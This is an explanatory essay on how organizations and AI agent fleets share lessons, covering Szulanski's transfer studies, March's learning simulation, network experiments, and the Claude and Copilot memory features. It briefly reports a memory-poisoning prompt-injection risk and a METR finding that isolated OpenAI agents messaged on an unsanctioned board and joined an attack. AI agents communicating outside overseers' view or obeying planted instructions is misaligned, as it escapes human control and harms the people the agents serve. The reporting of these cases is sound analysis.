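Causal ambiguity is the barrier most relevant to wrong lessons. In a hypothetical case, one Xerox branch repairs copiers faster than the others, and its manager credits a new checklist. The real reason is a stockroom clerk who guesses which parts each technician will need and packs them the night before. Head office sends the checklist to every branch, but repairs get no faster. The manager honestly reported what he saw, but nobody had tested which part of the branch's routine made its repairs faster.

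A practice that starts well can still fail later. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Szulanski's work, difficulties can lead a unit to abandon a new practice and return to its old one before the new one becomes routine. A company that checks compliance only in the first month would count the abandoned practice as a success.

Szulanski's result is a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way, because a failed transfer may lead the people involved to remember their relationship as worse than it was. They may also be more willing to tell a researcher that a practice was complicated than that they didn't want it. The study still gives managers a good reason to look beyond bonuses and appeals to share knowledge.

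In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski analysed 122 transfers within companies and found that adapting a practice to the receiving unit made transfers across borders harder. They had expected adaptation to make them easier. A unit that doesn't know why a practice works may remove the part that matters. It is also possible that units adapted the practices that were already giving them trouble.

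This finding is compatible with the consulting study, in which generic documents seemed to do harm, because Jensen and Szulanski measured how hard a practice was to transfer, while Haas and Hansen measured whether teams won their bids. Adapting a practice may be difficult and still improve a firm's results. The safest course is probably to copy a practice closely until someone knows which parts are essential, and then adapt the rest.

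Identical AI instances would avoid two of Szulanski's barriers, because they all have the same ability to understand a lesson and have no difficult relationships with each other. Causal ambiguity, or uncertainty about why a practice works, would remain. If a developer trains a fleet on records of successful work, every instance may learn to copy the checklist used in that work, even if the checklist didn't cause the success.

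### Why repair tips were easier to check

A Xerox reviewer could usually try a tip on another copier of the same model. If the fault disappeared, he had evidence within the hour that the tip worked. A consulting team spent one to three months preparing a bid and then learned only whether it had won, which also depended on the client's taste and the other firms' proposals. The team couldn't test whether borrowed slides had helped, because it couldn't present the same bid to the same client again without them.

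A useless repair tip is also less likely to seem to work by luck when the mechanical fault is persistent. If a fault would clear up by itself one time in 20, a useless tip would appear to work on three separate copiers about once in 8,000 tries. A sales pitch succeeds fairly often whether or not it is any good. Centra won 44% of its competitive bids, so a worthless pitch would win three in a row about 9% of the time.

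Suppose a better pitch raised the win rate from 44% to 54%, which would be worth a lot of money. Centra would need about 780 competitive bids, half with the new pitch and half without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Haas and Hansen chose their sample from 812 recent bids. If the same share of those were competitive as in their data, there were only about 450 competitive bids, too few to test one pitch.

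Copiers of the same model are also much more alike than clients are. A repair such as tightening a loose wire works just as well when every competitor knows it, but a striking sales argument loses force each time a competitor uses it. A reviewer who tested such an argument thoroughly and approved it for the whole firm could therefore make it less effective.

Some repair tips are hard to check. An intermittent fault may disappear for a week on its own, so a reviewer has to wait and count repeat calls, but can at least return to the same machine.

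## A simulated organization: what fast sharing does to knowledge

An organization that copies its best-informed members' beliefs into manuals and trains everyone from them can end up knowing less than if it had trained people more slowly. March (1991) demonstrated this with a computer simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Later experiments with groups of people have produced conflicting results about when fast sharing does this kind of harm, and a few researchers have tried similar experiments with AI agents.

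### Thirty facts and fifty members

March's simulated world consists of *m* facts, each randomly set to +1 or −1 with equal probability. One fact might be whether a certain lift fault usually comes from the connector, with +1 for yes and −1 for no.

The organization has *n* members and an "organizational code", which stands for the official beliefs in its manuals, procedures and customs. Each member's belief about each fact is recorded as +1, −1, or 0 for no opinion, and so is the code's. At the start, the members' beliefs are random and the code's are all 0. March used 30 facts and 50 members, and ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings.

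In each period, the members learn from the code. If the code contains a belief about a fact and a member's belief differs, the member adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁. If the code contains no belief about the fact, the member's belief stays the same.

The code also learns from the members, but only from those who are right about more facts than it is. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact, the code may switch to their view:

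probability of a switch = 1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ

Here *p*₂ sets how readily the code changes, and *k* is the number of better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it. Suppose the code gives the connector as the cause. Of the five members who are better informed than the code, four disagree and one agrees, so *k* is 3. If *p*₂ is 0.1, the probability that the code switches in this period is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. If *k* were 20, the probability would be about 0.88, so a large majority changes the code quickly even when *p*₂ is low.

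Members of this organization never observe facts. They copy the code and the code copies them, including any mistakes. Knowledge can grow only because the simulation scores everyone against reality and lets the code copy from those with higher scores. Real organizations rarely have such a score, so they have to check each lesson separately. Fast sharing harms March's organization even though the simulation does part of this checking for it.

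### How quick agreement fixes errors in place

Eventually every member agrees with the code about every fact, and nothing changes after that. March found that the organization knew more by then if its members had adopted the code's beliefs slowly. It knew the most by far when members learned slowly and the code learned quickly. When members learned quickly, the organization knew more if the code learned more slowly.

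The reason is that the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. In the first period, almost every member counts as better informed than the code, because the code starts with nothing right, while a typical member has ten facts right by luck. But the members' beliefs are random, so the first beliefs the code adopts are little better than chance.

Suppose the code gets one fact wrong this way. About 17 of the 50 members started with the right belief by chance. If *p*₁ is 0.9 and the code doesn't change, each of them has only a 1% chance of keeping that belief for two periods, so probably none will. If *p*₁ is 0.1, about 14 of the 17 will still hold it after two periods and about six after ten. This gives the code much longer to pick up the right belief from them, provided that those who hold it also know more than the code overall. The mistake becomes permanent once the last of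 them adopts the code's belief.

The harm is hard to notice because members usually gain from adopting the code's beliefs, which are closer to reality than the average member's. Each quick learner becomes better informed, but the organization loses someone who might have corrected the code.

Slow learning has a drawback too, since the organization takes longer to reach its final level of knowledge. March's comparison of final levels does not account for that delay. A company that needs a usable repair by Friday may reasonably prefer a quicker, less accurate answer.

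### Slow learners and newcomers

March then split the members into fast learners, with a *p*₁ of 0.9, and slow learners, with a *p*₁ of 0.1. Whatever the average speed, the mixed organization ended up with more knowledge than one whose members all learned at that speed. Before everyone agreed, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement and the fast learners got most of the benefit.

This makes the best mixture hard to reach in a human organization, because nobody has an obvious reason to volunteer as a slow learner. An AI developer doesn't need volunteers and can use a staged release to keep part of a fleet different for a while.

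Staff turnover can also preserve disagreement. March gave each member a chance of leaving in each period and replaced those who left with newcomers who held random beliefs. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. Turnover made the code worse when members learned slowly, but a moderate amount made it better when they learned quickly, because the veterans' knowledge was already in the code and newcomers were occasionally right about something the code had wrong. March noted that turnover would help much less if the organization recruited people who already thought as it did.

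Newcomers mattered even more in another version of the simulation, where each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first and then fell until it was no better than guessing. Agreement alone is enough to cause this decline. If an organization's beliefs stopped changing when it had all 30 facts right, it would be right about only 56% of them on average after 50 periods, and 51% after 100. With 10% turnover per period, the code's knowledge stayed moderate throughout, though the average member knew less than the code.

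A developer that loads new weights into every instance at once has in effect set *p*₁ to 1. In March's simulation, every member would then adopt each of the code's opinions immediately, leaving nobody to correct it. Unlike the members of March's organization, instances in a real AI fleet can see whether their own work succeeds. If the shared method is plainly wrong, failures will accumulate and someone can investigate. But if it works fairly well, a better method may go undiscovered because no instance is trying it.

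### When limited contact helped

In March's model, members can share beliefs only through the code. Other researchers have studied networks in which people or simulated agents see each other's solutions directly. They call a network efficient if a discovery can get from one member to another in few steps.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated such networks in 2007. They used rugged problems, which have many solutions that are better than any similar solution but aren't the best available. A search that makes only small improvements can get stuck on one of these. According to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), Lazer and Friedman argued that less connected groups could do better on complex problems because they kept exploring different solutions.

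Derex and Boyd found this effect in people in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Their players worked in groups of six to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Each player had 72 attempts and began with six ingredients, which they could combine three at a time. Certain combinations unlocked a new ingredient on one of two paths, A or B, and each new ingredient made the next one on that path possible. After the third step on either path, a player could go further only by combining discoveries from both.

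In half the groups, all six players saw everyone's remedies after every attempt. In the others, players worked in pairs, and from the 36th attempt players occasionally moved between pairs. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports 144 players, which makes 24 groups, 12 of each kind.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step on path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
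| Reached the third step on path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Reached both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

If the amount of contact made no difference, a split as lopsided as 0 against 7 would happen only about once in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups led early, but they produced their best remedy after 35 attempts on average, with half their attempts left. Players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts in almost 70% of cases. Soon everyone in the group was on the same path, and going back to the start of the other path would have lowered their scores.

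Separation didn't guarantee success. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they met.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, got a similar result with a more realistic task. They ran 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve statistical models and adopted a new solution only if it was better than their own. The groups with less efficient networks did better in every competition, on both their average solution and their best one.

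### When fast sharing helped

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in 2012. In their experiment, groups of 16 people searched a map for the spot with the highest hidden payoff. In each of 15 rounds, every player chose a spot and could see the past choices and payoffs of three others. Mason and Watts tested eight networks, in which the average number of steps between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on maps with many misleading hills.

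Derex and Boyd attributed the conflict to the kind of problem. On the map, a player can choose any spot at any time, so a group stuck on a low hill can escape with one good guess. A group stuck in the remedy game can't escape by guessing, because it can't use ingredients it hasn't unlocked. The map also has a single best spot, so players never have to combine discoveries from two places.

How people copy also matters. Mason and Watts's players copied each other only partly and imprecisely, so some variety survived even in the efficient networks, whereas Brackbill and Centola's data scientists moved only to better solutions. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of another study, reports that efficient networks do better when members follow the most common solution, and less efficient ones do better when members copy the group's best performer.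 A common solution takes time to emerge, which presumably gives people longer to explore.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) used a simulation to distinguish copying from collaboration. When agents mostly copied, inefficient networks gave better results, and groups often did worse than individuals who shared nothing. When agents mostly collaborated, combining different skills to produce solutions none of them could have reached alone, highly connected networks did better. Most lessons databases are meant for passing on finished answers, which is copying in this sense.

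The effect of sharing can differ between stages of the same task. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) varied the networks of 16-person groups and found that dense clusters of contacts led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. An organization might therefore share evidence with everyone immediately but ask people to explain it separately.

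Which network wins also depends on how researchers keep score. Mason and Watts's groups earned points in every round, which rewarded finding a good spot early. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups would have won if the game had ended after 30 attempts.

The result in favour of fast sharing is also less secure than it looks. When He and colleagues reanalysed 232 of the original human games, they found that each extra step between players was associated with a score about 4.65 points lower. This was statistically significant at the usual 5% level when they treated each game as independent (*p* = 0.010), but there were only eight networks, and it was not significant when they compared the eight network averages (*p* = 0.082). Every player also had exactly three contacts, so the experiment compared slower and faster spread of information. It didn't test what happens when everyone sees everything,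 as in Derex and Boyd's connected groups or an AI fleet given new weights.

The map is the closer comparison for a repair tip like the one about the lift connector. A mechanic can try any repair on the next lift, and trying one doesn't rule out another, so the company loses little by sharing a well-tested tip quickly. A choice that later work builds on, such as the basic design of a large program, is more like the remedy game. By the time the design's weaknesses show, switching to another may take too much work. For such choices, it makes sense to let separate groups pursue different options for a while before they compare results.

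Too much separation would also do harm. Derex and Boyd pointed out that players in their game could learn a discovery effortlessly, whereas small isolated groups in the real world are more likely to lose what they know. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) concluded in *Divide and conquer* that intermediate levels of fragmentation work best.

### Sixteen AI agents on the same map

He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's game with AI agents in 2026. Sixteen instances of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, searched a grid of 101 by 101 points for 15 rounds. Each instance received its own history and those of three neighbours. The researchers used the same eight networks and 60 new maps at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 480 games per type of agent.

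With the ordinary instructions, the instances chose the exact centre of the map for 7,677 of their 7,680 first guesses. They knew they were playing in a network, but nobody had told them to spread out. Sixteen instances therefore learned no more from the first round than one would have, and the choice of network made no clear difference to their scores.

The researchers then added one sentence telling each instance to choose its first point at random. This variety at the start raised the average score by 9.44 points out of 100. Shorter paths now helped too, but only about a quarter as much, with the fastest network scoring about 2.3 points higher than the slowest.

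The table compares these agents with people and with two standard search programs, which use statistics to decide where to look next. An agent "copied" if its guess was within three grid units of a neighbour's previous guess. The last column shows the correlation between an individual's copying rate and score, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

| Players | Score change per extra step between players | Copying rate | Average distance apart in last round | Link between copying and score |
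|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, ordinary instructions | −0.41, no clear effect | 77% | 2–3 | 0.25 |
| AI agents, random first guess | −1.37 | 86% | 2–3 | 0.42 |
| Search programs | −0.99 and −1.26 | 74–75% | 2–3 | 0.87–0.90 |
| People, on different maps | −4.65 | 54% | 10 | 0.69 |

The AI agents copied more than people did and ended up much closer together. The search programs bunched just as tightly, but they found a near-perfect spot in 91–99% of games, depending on difficulty, compared with 62–76% for the agents with a random start and 25–54% for those with ordinary instructions. Bunching does little harm if the group has already found the best spot, but the AI agents often settled before finding it.

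He and colleagues conclude that the AI agents copied positions without paying enough attention to how well those positions scored. The weak link between copying and score fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent that stays near its neighbours at a very good position also counts as copying. A group that finds the top early will therefore have both a high copying rate and a high score.

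The experiment used one model, one set of instructions and a simple map, so other models may not all start in the centre. But it shows how a fleet could lose variety before it shares anything, because its instances make the same first choice.

### Variety in research ideas

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines the writing of research proposals, a task with no single best answer. Groups of AI agents discussed 20 research topics and wrote more than 10,000 proposals, 1,000 for each way of organizing the discussion. Most of the experiments used the model DeepSeek-V3. The researchers estimated the number of distinct ideas in a set of proposals with the Vendi score, which agreed with human experts' comparisons 87% of the time.

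Groups of agents playing junior researchers with no leader scored 8.08. Groups playing experts from different fields scored only 4.65, and groups with a senior leader also produced similar proposals. But when the agents discussed as equals, senior roles produced more variety than junior ones, so these results don't show that a developer needs junior roles. The combination of expertise and hierarchy seems to have reduced variety.

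Going from three agents to seven raised the estimated number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Changing how the agents talked worked better. When they wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, they started with more variety than in an ordinary discussion. Splitting them into subgroups kept more criticism going in the later rounds. But subgroups reduced variety for o1-mini, and GPT-5.1's proposals stayed close together under every arrangement the researchers tried.

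The expert groups' proposals scored slightly better on average, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88 for the junior groups, although DeepSeek-V3 itself scored them. Whether that outweighs the loss of variety depends on what the proposals are for. A second model in March's 1991 paper covers organizations that compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, an organization's chance of winning depends more on how much its results vary and less on their average. A laboratory that needs one outstanding idea might therefore prefer the more varied set. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the best idea in that set was better.

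*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI agents, reports that AI agents do best in moderately sparse networks, which let useful information spread while limiting the spread of mistakes. The experiment by He and colleagues can't confirm this, because all eight of its networks had the same number of links. The agents in both this experiment and Chen's shared their knowledge as text, so neither experiment tested sharing through weights.

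## AI agents that share written lessons

Anthropic and GitHub both sell AI agents that write notes as they work and share them with other agents. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Neither product tests whether a note's advice works before other agents can read it. In experiments, strict checks on what agents stored improved their work, while unchecked records and instructions that models wrote for themselves often made it worse.

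### Memory kept as files

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched a platform called Claude Managed Agents in April 2026. An agent on the platform works in sessions and keeps its notes from one session to the next in a memory store. According to Anthropic's manual, *Using agent memory*, the store appears to the agent as a folder of text documents, which it reads and edits with the same tools it uses for other files. A short message in the agent's instructions gives the folder's location.

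Suppose a company uses these agents to enter invoices in its accounts. One agent gets an invoice from Lyon dated 03/04, sees from the delivery slip that this means 3 April, and writes in the store that invoice dates put the day first. Every other session that shares the store can now read the note, and an agent in one of them enters an American supplier's 03/04 as 3 April, although the supplier meant 4 March. The note needed a scope condition, but the product doesn't prompt agents to add one.

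The company can limit this kind of damage by deciding who may write. A session can change a store unless the developer makes the store read-only, in which case the file system rejects any changes. Anthropic suggests a read-only store for shared reference material and separate writable stores for each user, team or project. One session can use up to eight stores. An accountant could then read the agents' own notes and copy the good ones into the shared store. This would add validation between capture and distribution, but the company has to organize it.

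Leaving a store writable is risky when agents read untrusted text. In June 2026 Anthropic warned developers that someone could hide instructions in a web page or a user's message and trick an agent into saving malicious notes, which later sessions would treat as trusted memory. Making the store read-only prevents this, but it also stops the agent from adding anything useful.

The platform also logs every change and the session that made it. If the accountant finds the bad note about dates, she can trace it to the session that handled the Lyon invoice and see how the mistake arose. To restore the note, she has to find the earlier version and copy its text back manually. The platform may delete old versions after 30 days, but it always keeps the recent versions of any note that still exists. Restoring the note doesn't correct the invoices that agents have already entered wrongly.

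A log of this kind covers only the stores a developer has set up. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that many of them had joined an attack.

### Dreaming

Over many sessions, a store fills with duplicates, contradictions and outdated notes. Anthropic introduced "dreaming" in May 2026 to clean it up. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a model reads one store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted notes with the latest value, and adds patterns it found in the transcripts. This takes a few minutes to a few hours. The original store is unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one if needed.

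Dreaming does the job of the analysts at the Center for Army Lessons Learned, who looked for problems that recurred across units. It draws on transcripts as well as notes, and the transcripts include failures that no agent wrote down. A model that counted these failures could identify some of the procedures that had succeeded only by chance.

But 100 sessions is a small sample for this purpose. Suppose agents normally succeed 80% of the time, and half of the sessions used a new procedure. The procedure would have to raise the success rate to about 98%, or lower it to about 54%, for a test at the usual 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most useful tips, and most harmful ones, have smaller effects than that.

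The cleaning can also introduce errors. Merging duplicates can hide how common a problem is, as happened in the US Navy's lessons database. Replacing a contradicted note with the latest value works well for a changed price list but badly for the invoices, where the right date format depends on the supplier. If an agent that had just handled the American supplier wrote that dates put the month first, the new store might keep only that note.

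A person can catch such errors, but review is optional. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes before they take effect. A store can hold 10,000 notes, and reviewing all of them at a minute each would take about 167 hours.

Anthropic released another feature at the same time, called outcomes, that could make reviews more reliable. The developer describes what good work looks like, and a separate grader compares the agent's output with that description without seeing the agent's reasoning. If the output falls short, the agent tries again, up to three times by default, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. The grader evaluates work rather than lessons, but a developer who kept the grades would have better evidence than the agent's own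 opinion of whether a method had worked.

### Checking a fact against the code

GitHub hosts software projects, each in its own repository of code and documents. Its Copilot agents write and review code in these repositories and share a memory of facts about each one. These facts come with citations to the lines of code that support them, unlike Anthropic's general-purpose notes.

GitHub (2026) gives the example of a version number that appears in three files, for the client program, the server and the documentation. An agent reviewing a developer's work notices that she updated all three together. It saves the fact that the numbers must match, along with its reason and the location of each number. When another agent later changes the number in one file, it has this fact in its instructions and can update the other two.

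GitHub instructs Copilot agents to open the cited lines before relying on a stored fact. If the code contradicts the fact, or the lines no longer exist, the agent should save a corrected version. If the cited lines support the fact and it is useful, the agent should save it again, which renews its date. GitHub found that checking the citations takes only a few quick reads. It had considered running a separate service to tidy the memory instead but thought that would be complicated and expensive.

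According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot deletes a fact that goes unused for 28 days, though the clock may restart whenever an agent checks and uses the fact. This removes facts that agents don't use, whether or not they are correct. A wrong fact that agents use often could last for years if its citations kept passing the check, while a correct fact about a yearly task would be deleted before the task came up again.

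The check can establish that the cited code exists and agrees with the fact, but not that the advice is right. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) therefore overstates the check's effect when it claims that "stale or inaccurate context is never used". In the example, an agent that opens the three files would see three identical numbers even if they matched by coincidence. Xerox's reviewers could test a repair tip more rigorously by trying the repair.

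GitHub tested the check by planting false facts in repositories. The facts contradicted the code, and their citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. Agents caught and corrected them in every case, though GitHub doesn't say how many it tested. These were also the easiest errors to catch. A harder test would plant bad advice with accurate citations, such as a recommendation to use a slow method that the code actually uses.

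The product does strictly limit where agents can use a fact, allowing it only in the repository where it arose. The same limit would have kept the lift mechanic's tip in the seaside town, but it would also have kept a good tip from reaching the next town along the coast. Only people with permission to change the code can trigger the work that creates a fact.

People can intervene in Copilot's shared memory, with some effort. In May, GitHub (2026) announced an update that lets a repository's administrators switch the memory off, although existing facts stay in place. When Copilot asks a user for permission to save something, it now states whether everyone working on the repository will see it. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, deleting a fact removes it for everyone, but asking the agent to forget it only counts as a vote against it. For memory files kept on a programmer's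 own machine, Microsoft advises teams to put reviewed conventions in the project's documentation and use memory for knowledge that nobody has reviewed yet, which is close to the distinction between a lesson and an observation.

### How the products fit the five steps

| Step | Claude Managed Agents | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Agents write notes if the developer attaches a writable store | Agents save facts with a reason and citations |
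| Validation | Optional: a person can review notes or the result of dreaming | The agent checks citations before each use; no required test of the advice |
| Distribution | Automatic for every session that shares the store | Automatic within one repository |
| Application | Left to the agent | Left to the agent |
| Verification | Missing unless the developer measures results | GitHub tested the whole feature, not each fact |

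Distribution, the step where NASA's database failed, takes almost no effort in either product. Copilot adds facts to the agent's instructions, and Claude's agents are at least told that the folder exists. The weak steps are now validation and verification, and customers who don't add their own checks rely on the judgment of the model that wrote the notes.

The published evidence that memory improves agents' work comes mostly from the companies that sell it and their customers. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese company Rakuten claims that its agents made 97% fewer first-pass errors, at 27% lower cost. Wisedocs claims that memory made its document checking 30% faster. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, claims that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests of dreaming. If that refers to the share of tasks completed, Harvey's agents completed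 at most about one in six before. None of these companies explains what it compared or how many tasks it counted, so other customers can learn little from the figures about what to expect.

GitHub's evidence is better, though it too was testing its own product. It ran A/B tests, which give a feature to some users and withhold it from others. Developers accepted 90% of the changes that Copilot's coding agent proposed with memory, compared with 83% without it. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews was 77% with memory and 75% without. GitHub reports a *p*-value below 0.00001 for both differences, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the two-point difference, a *p*-value that low would require roughly 18,000 rated comments in each group. However, the results average over all the facts in memory, so the benefits of good facts could mask the harm from bad ones. Developers may also have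 accepted changes without noticing errors in them.

### Agents copy old work, errors included

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong, Lin and colleagues tested what happens when agents learn from a growing collection of their own work. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One answered 2,392 questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path in 2,000 traffic scenes, and the third identified attacks on a computer network in 1,200 cases. For each task, the software found the most similar past tasks in memory and showed the agent how it had handled them.

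Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. The researchers then compared four rules for adding to them.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All its work | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that an AI model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

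*Share of tasks the agent got right, or for driving, completed successfully.*

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and clearly worse for two of the agents. When a new task closely resembled an old one, the agents tended to produce work much like the old work, whether or not it was good. If they copied a mistake and stored the result, the next agent to face a similar task had two bad examples to copy. To confirm that mistakes were the problem, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with correct answers in place of the agent's own past work. The agent immediately performed better, and when it stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened over time.

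The last row of the table is an upper limit, because the researchers simulated a careful human reviewer by looking up the right answer. A company rarely has the right answers already, since it uses the agent to find them. The AI reviewer is more realistic. It nearly doubled the score on hospital records but made the driving agent perform worse than if it had stored nothing new.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had led to poor results. After agents had used a record more than a set number of times, the software worked out:

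average result = total score of the tasks that used the record / number of those tasks

If the average was too low, the software deleted the record. This verifies individual records, which the products above do not do. When the software scored tasks against the right answers, deletion raised accuracy further, to 42.7% on hospital records and 67.7% on network attacks. When an AI model did the scoring, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because poor scoring lets bad records in and then deletes good ones.

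A developer using Claude's memory could calculate a similar average, because the platform records which files an agent opens. The developer would need to interpret it carefully, since agents might open a note about difficult invoices only when an invoice is difficult.

### Rules that outlive their evidence

The agents in those tests stored observations of what they had done, while most lessons-learned systems go further and store conclusions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, October 2026) compared the two approaches using three open-weight models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B). The agents did simulated household chores, shopped on a mock website and carried out school science experiments. After the agents had completed ten rounds of learning, the researchers tested them on tasks they had not learned from.

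| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a standard design called ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries drawn from past work | 49.0% |
| Records of past work, plus the rules | 49.3% |
| Records of past work | 53.5% |
| Records, with advice written for each task and then thrown away | 59.9% |

Averaged over nine combinations of model and task, stored rules were better than no memory, but raw records were better than rules. Adding rules to the records made results worse in most of the combinations. The best method was to keep the records and work out fresh advice for each task when it seemed worthwhile. In a direct comparison, agents wrote the same sort of advice but saved it for later. Llama-4-Scout's success rate on household chores fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, while the stronger Qwen model's fell from 96.0% to 92.7%.

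Advice written for the current task can take its circumstances into account. A saved rule has to state when it applies, and the agent that writes it may not know which circumstances mattered. If the invoice agents had kept the Lyon invoice and its delivery slip instead of a rule about dates, an agent with an American invoice would at least have seen that the example came from France.

Wang and colleagues also describe how a wrong rule can return after someone deletes it. An agent follows the rule, and its mistakes go into the record. Later an agent reads the record, takes the mistakes for normal practice and writes the rule again. Dreaming could also restore a deleted rule, because it reads old transcripts along with the notes. The accountant might delete the note about dates, only to find it in the new store a week later, drawn from a hundred sessions that had followed it. Anyone who corrects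 a note would therefore be wise to exclude the sessions it misled from the transcripts that dreaming reads. The evidence for this cycle is weaker than the evidence on success rates, because the researchers found only an association between flawed old rules and flawed new ones.

Discarding all rules would be an overreaction. It means working out the same advice repeatedly, although in this study the method still needed the fewest model calls on average, partly because agents finished some tasks in fewer steps. It also gives people no short list of lessons to inspect. The study's models were smaller than those that run Anthropic's product, so their rules may have been worse.

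### Instructions from people and from models

Tests with stronger models suggest that writing good general instructions is hard for them too. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents benefit from skills, which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or examples. It used 87 tasks in fields from finance to cybersecurity, with automatic tests to decide whether an agent had succeeded. Skills that people had written or selected improved results for all 18 combinations of model and agent software, raising the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

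For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before starting the task.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Skills curated by people | Skills written by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

All three agents would have done better without the skills they wrote. Li and colleagues found three causes in the agents' logs: some agents never found the skills they had written, some put effort into writing skills when they needed it for the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. Only the third cause involves a wrong lesson. The first is a failure of distribution and the second is a waste of time, and NASA's project managers complained about similar problems.

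The agents wrote these skills before trying the task, so the experiment tests whether a model can write down useful general knowledge, not whether it can learn from experience. An agent might write better skills after working on the task. The benefit of the human-written skills is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

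*SkillsBench* originally found that skills written by agents lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on average, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills. Skills written by people also lowered performance on 16 of 84 tasks, by up to 39.3 points, typically where the model already did well and the skill gave conflicting guidance. The tasks have changed since then, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, and so have the models. The larger losses in the newer results therefore don't show that models have become worse at writing instructions.

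More than 60,000 public software repositories give agents standing instructions in a file named AGENTS.md, a practice that agent developers recommend. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested these files on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones, using four models: Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder.

Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others, while files written by the projects' own developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files on the same tasks (*p* = 0.038). The model-written files also raised the cost of each task by 20% to 23%, because the agents followed the instructions and explored and tested more.

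Accurate text can take up time without improving the result, as with the consulting firm's library. Gloaguen and colleagues found that project overviews, which are common in context files, did not help. They recommend that people write only what an agent couldn't find elsewhere, such as an unusual convention. The evidence on efficiency isn't all negative. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which the files made Codex agents more efficient, but that study did not control for how the agents received them.

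GitHub's seven-point gain seems to conflict with these results. Copilot's facts may help more because they are short, come from work on the same repository and must pass a check against the code, whereas a model-written AGENTS.md is meant to describe the whole project in advance. The studies also measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, while GitHub counted changes that developers accepted. A note about how a team names its log files could easily determine whether a developer on that team accepts a change, even though it won't help the code pass a test.

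## Waymo: one software fix sent to every robotaxi

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can change how all its cars drive by sending them new software. In November 2025 it sent an update to correct a fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses, and every affected car had the update by 17 November. But on 1 December a camera on a school bus in Austin, Texas, filmed another Waymo car illegally passing the bus, and several more Waymo cars passed school buses illegally that winter.

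When a school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. A car with new driving software does not revert to how it drove before, so the trouble in Austin was not that the correction failed to reach the cars.

### How a robotaxi fleet learns

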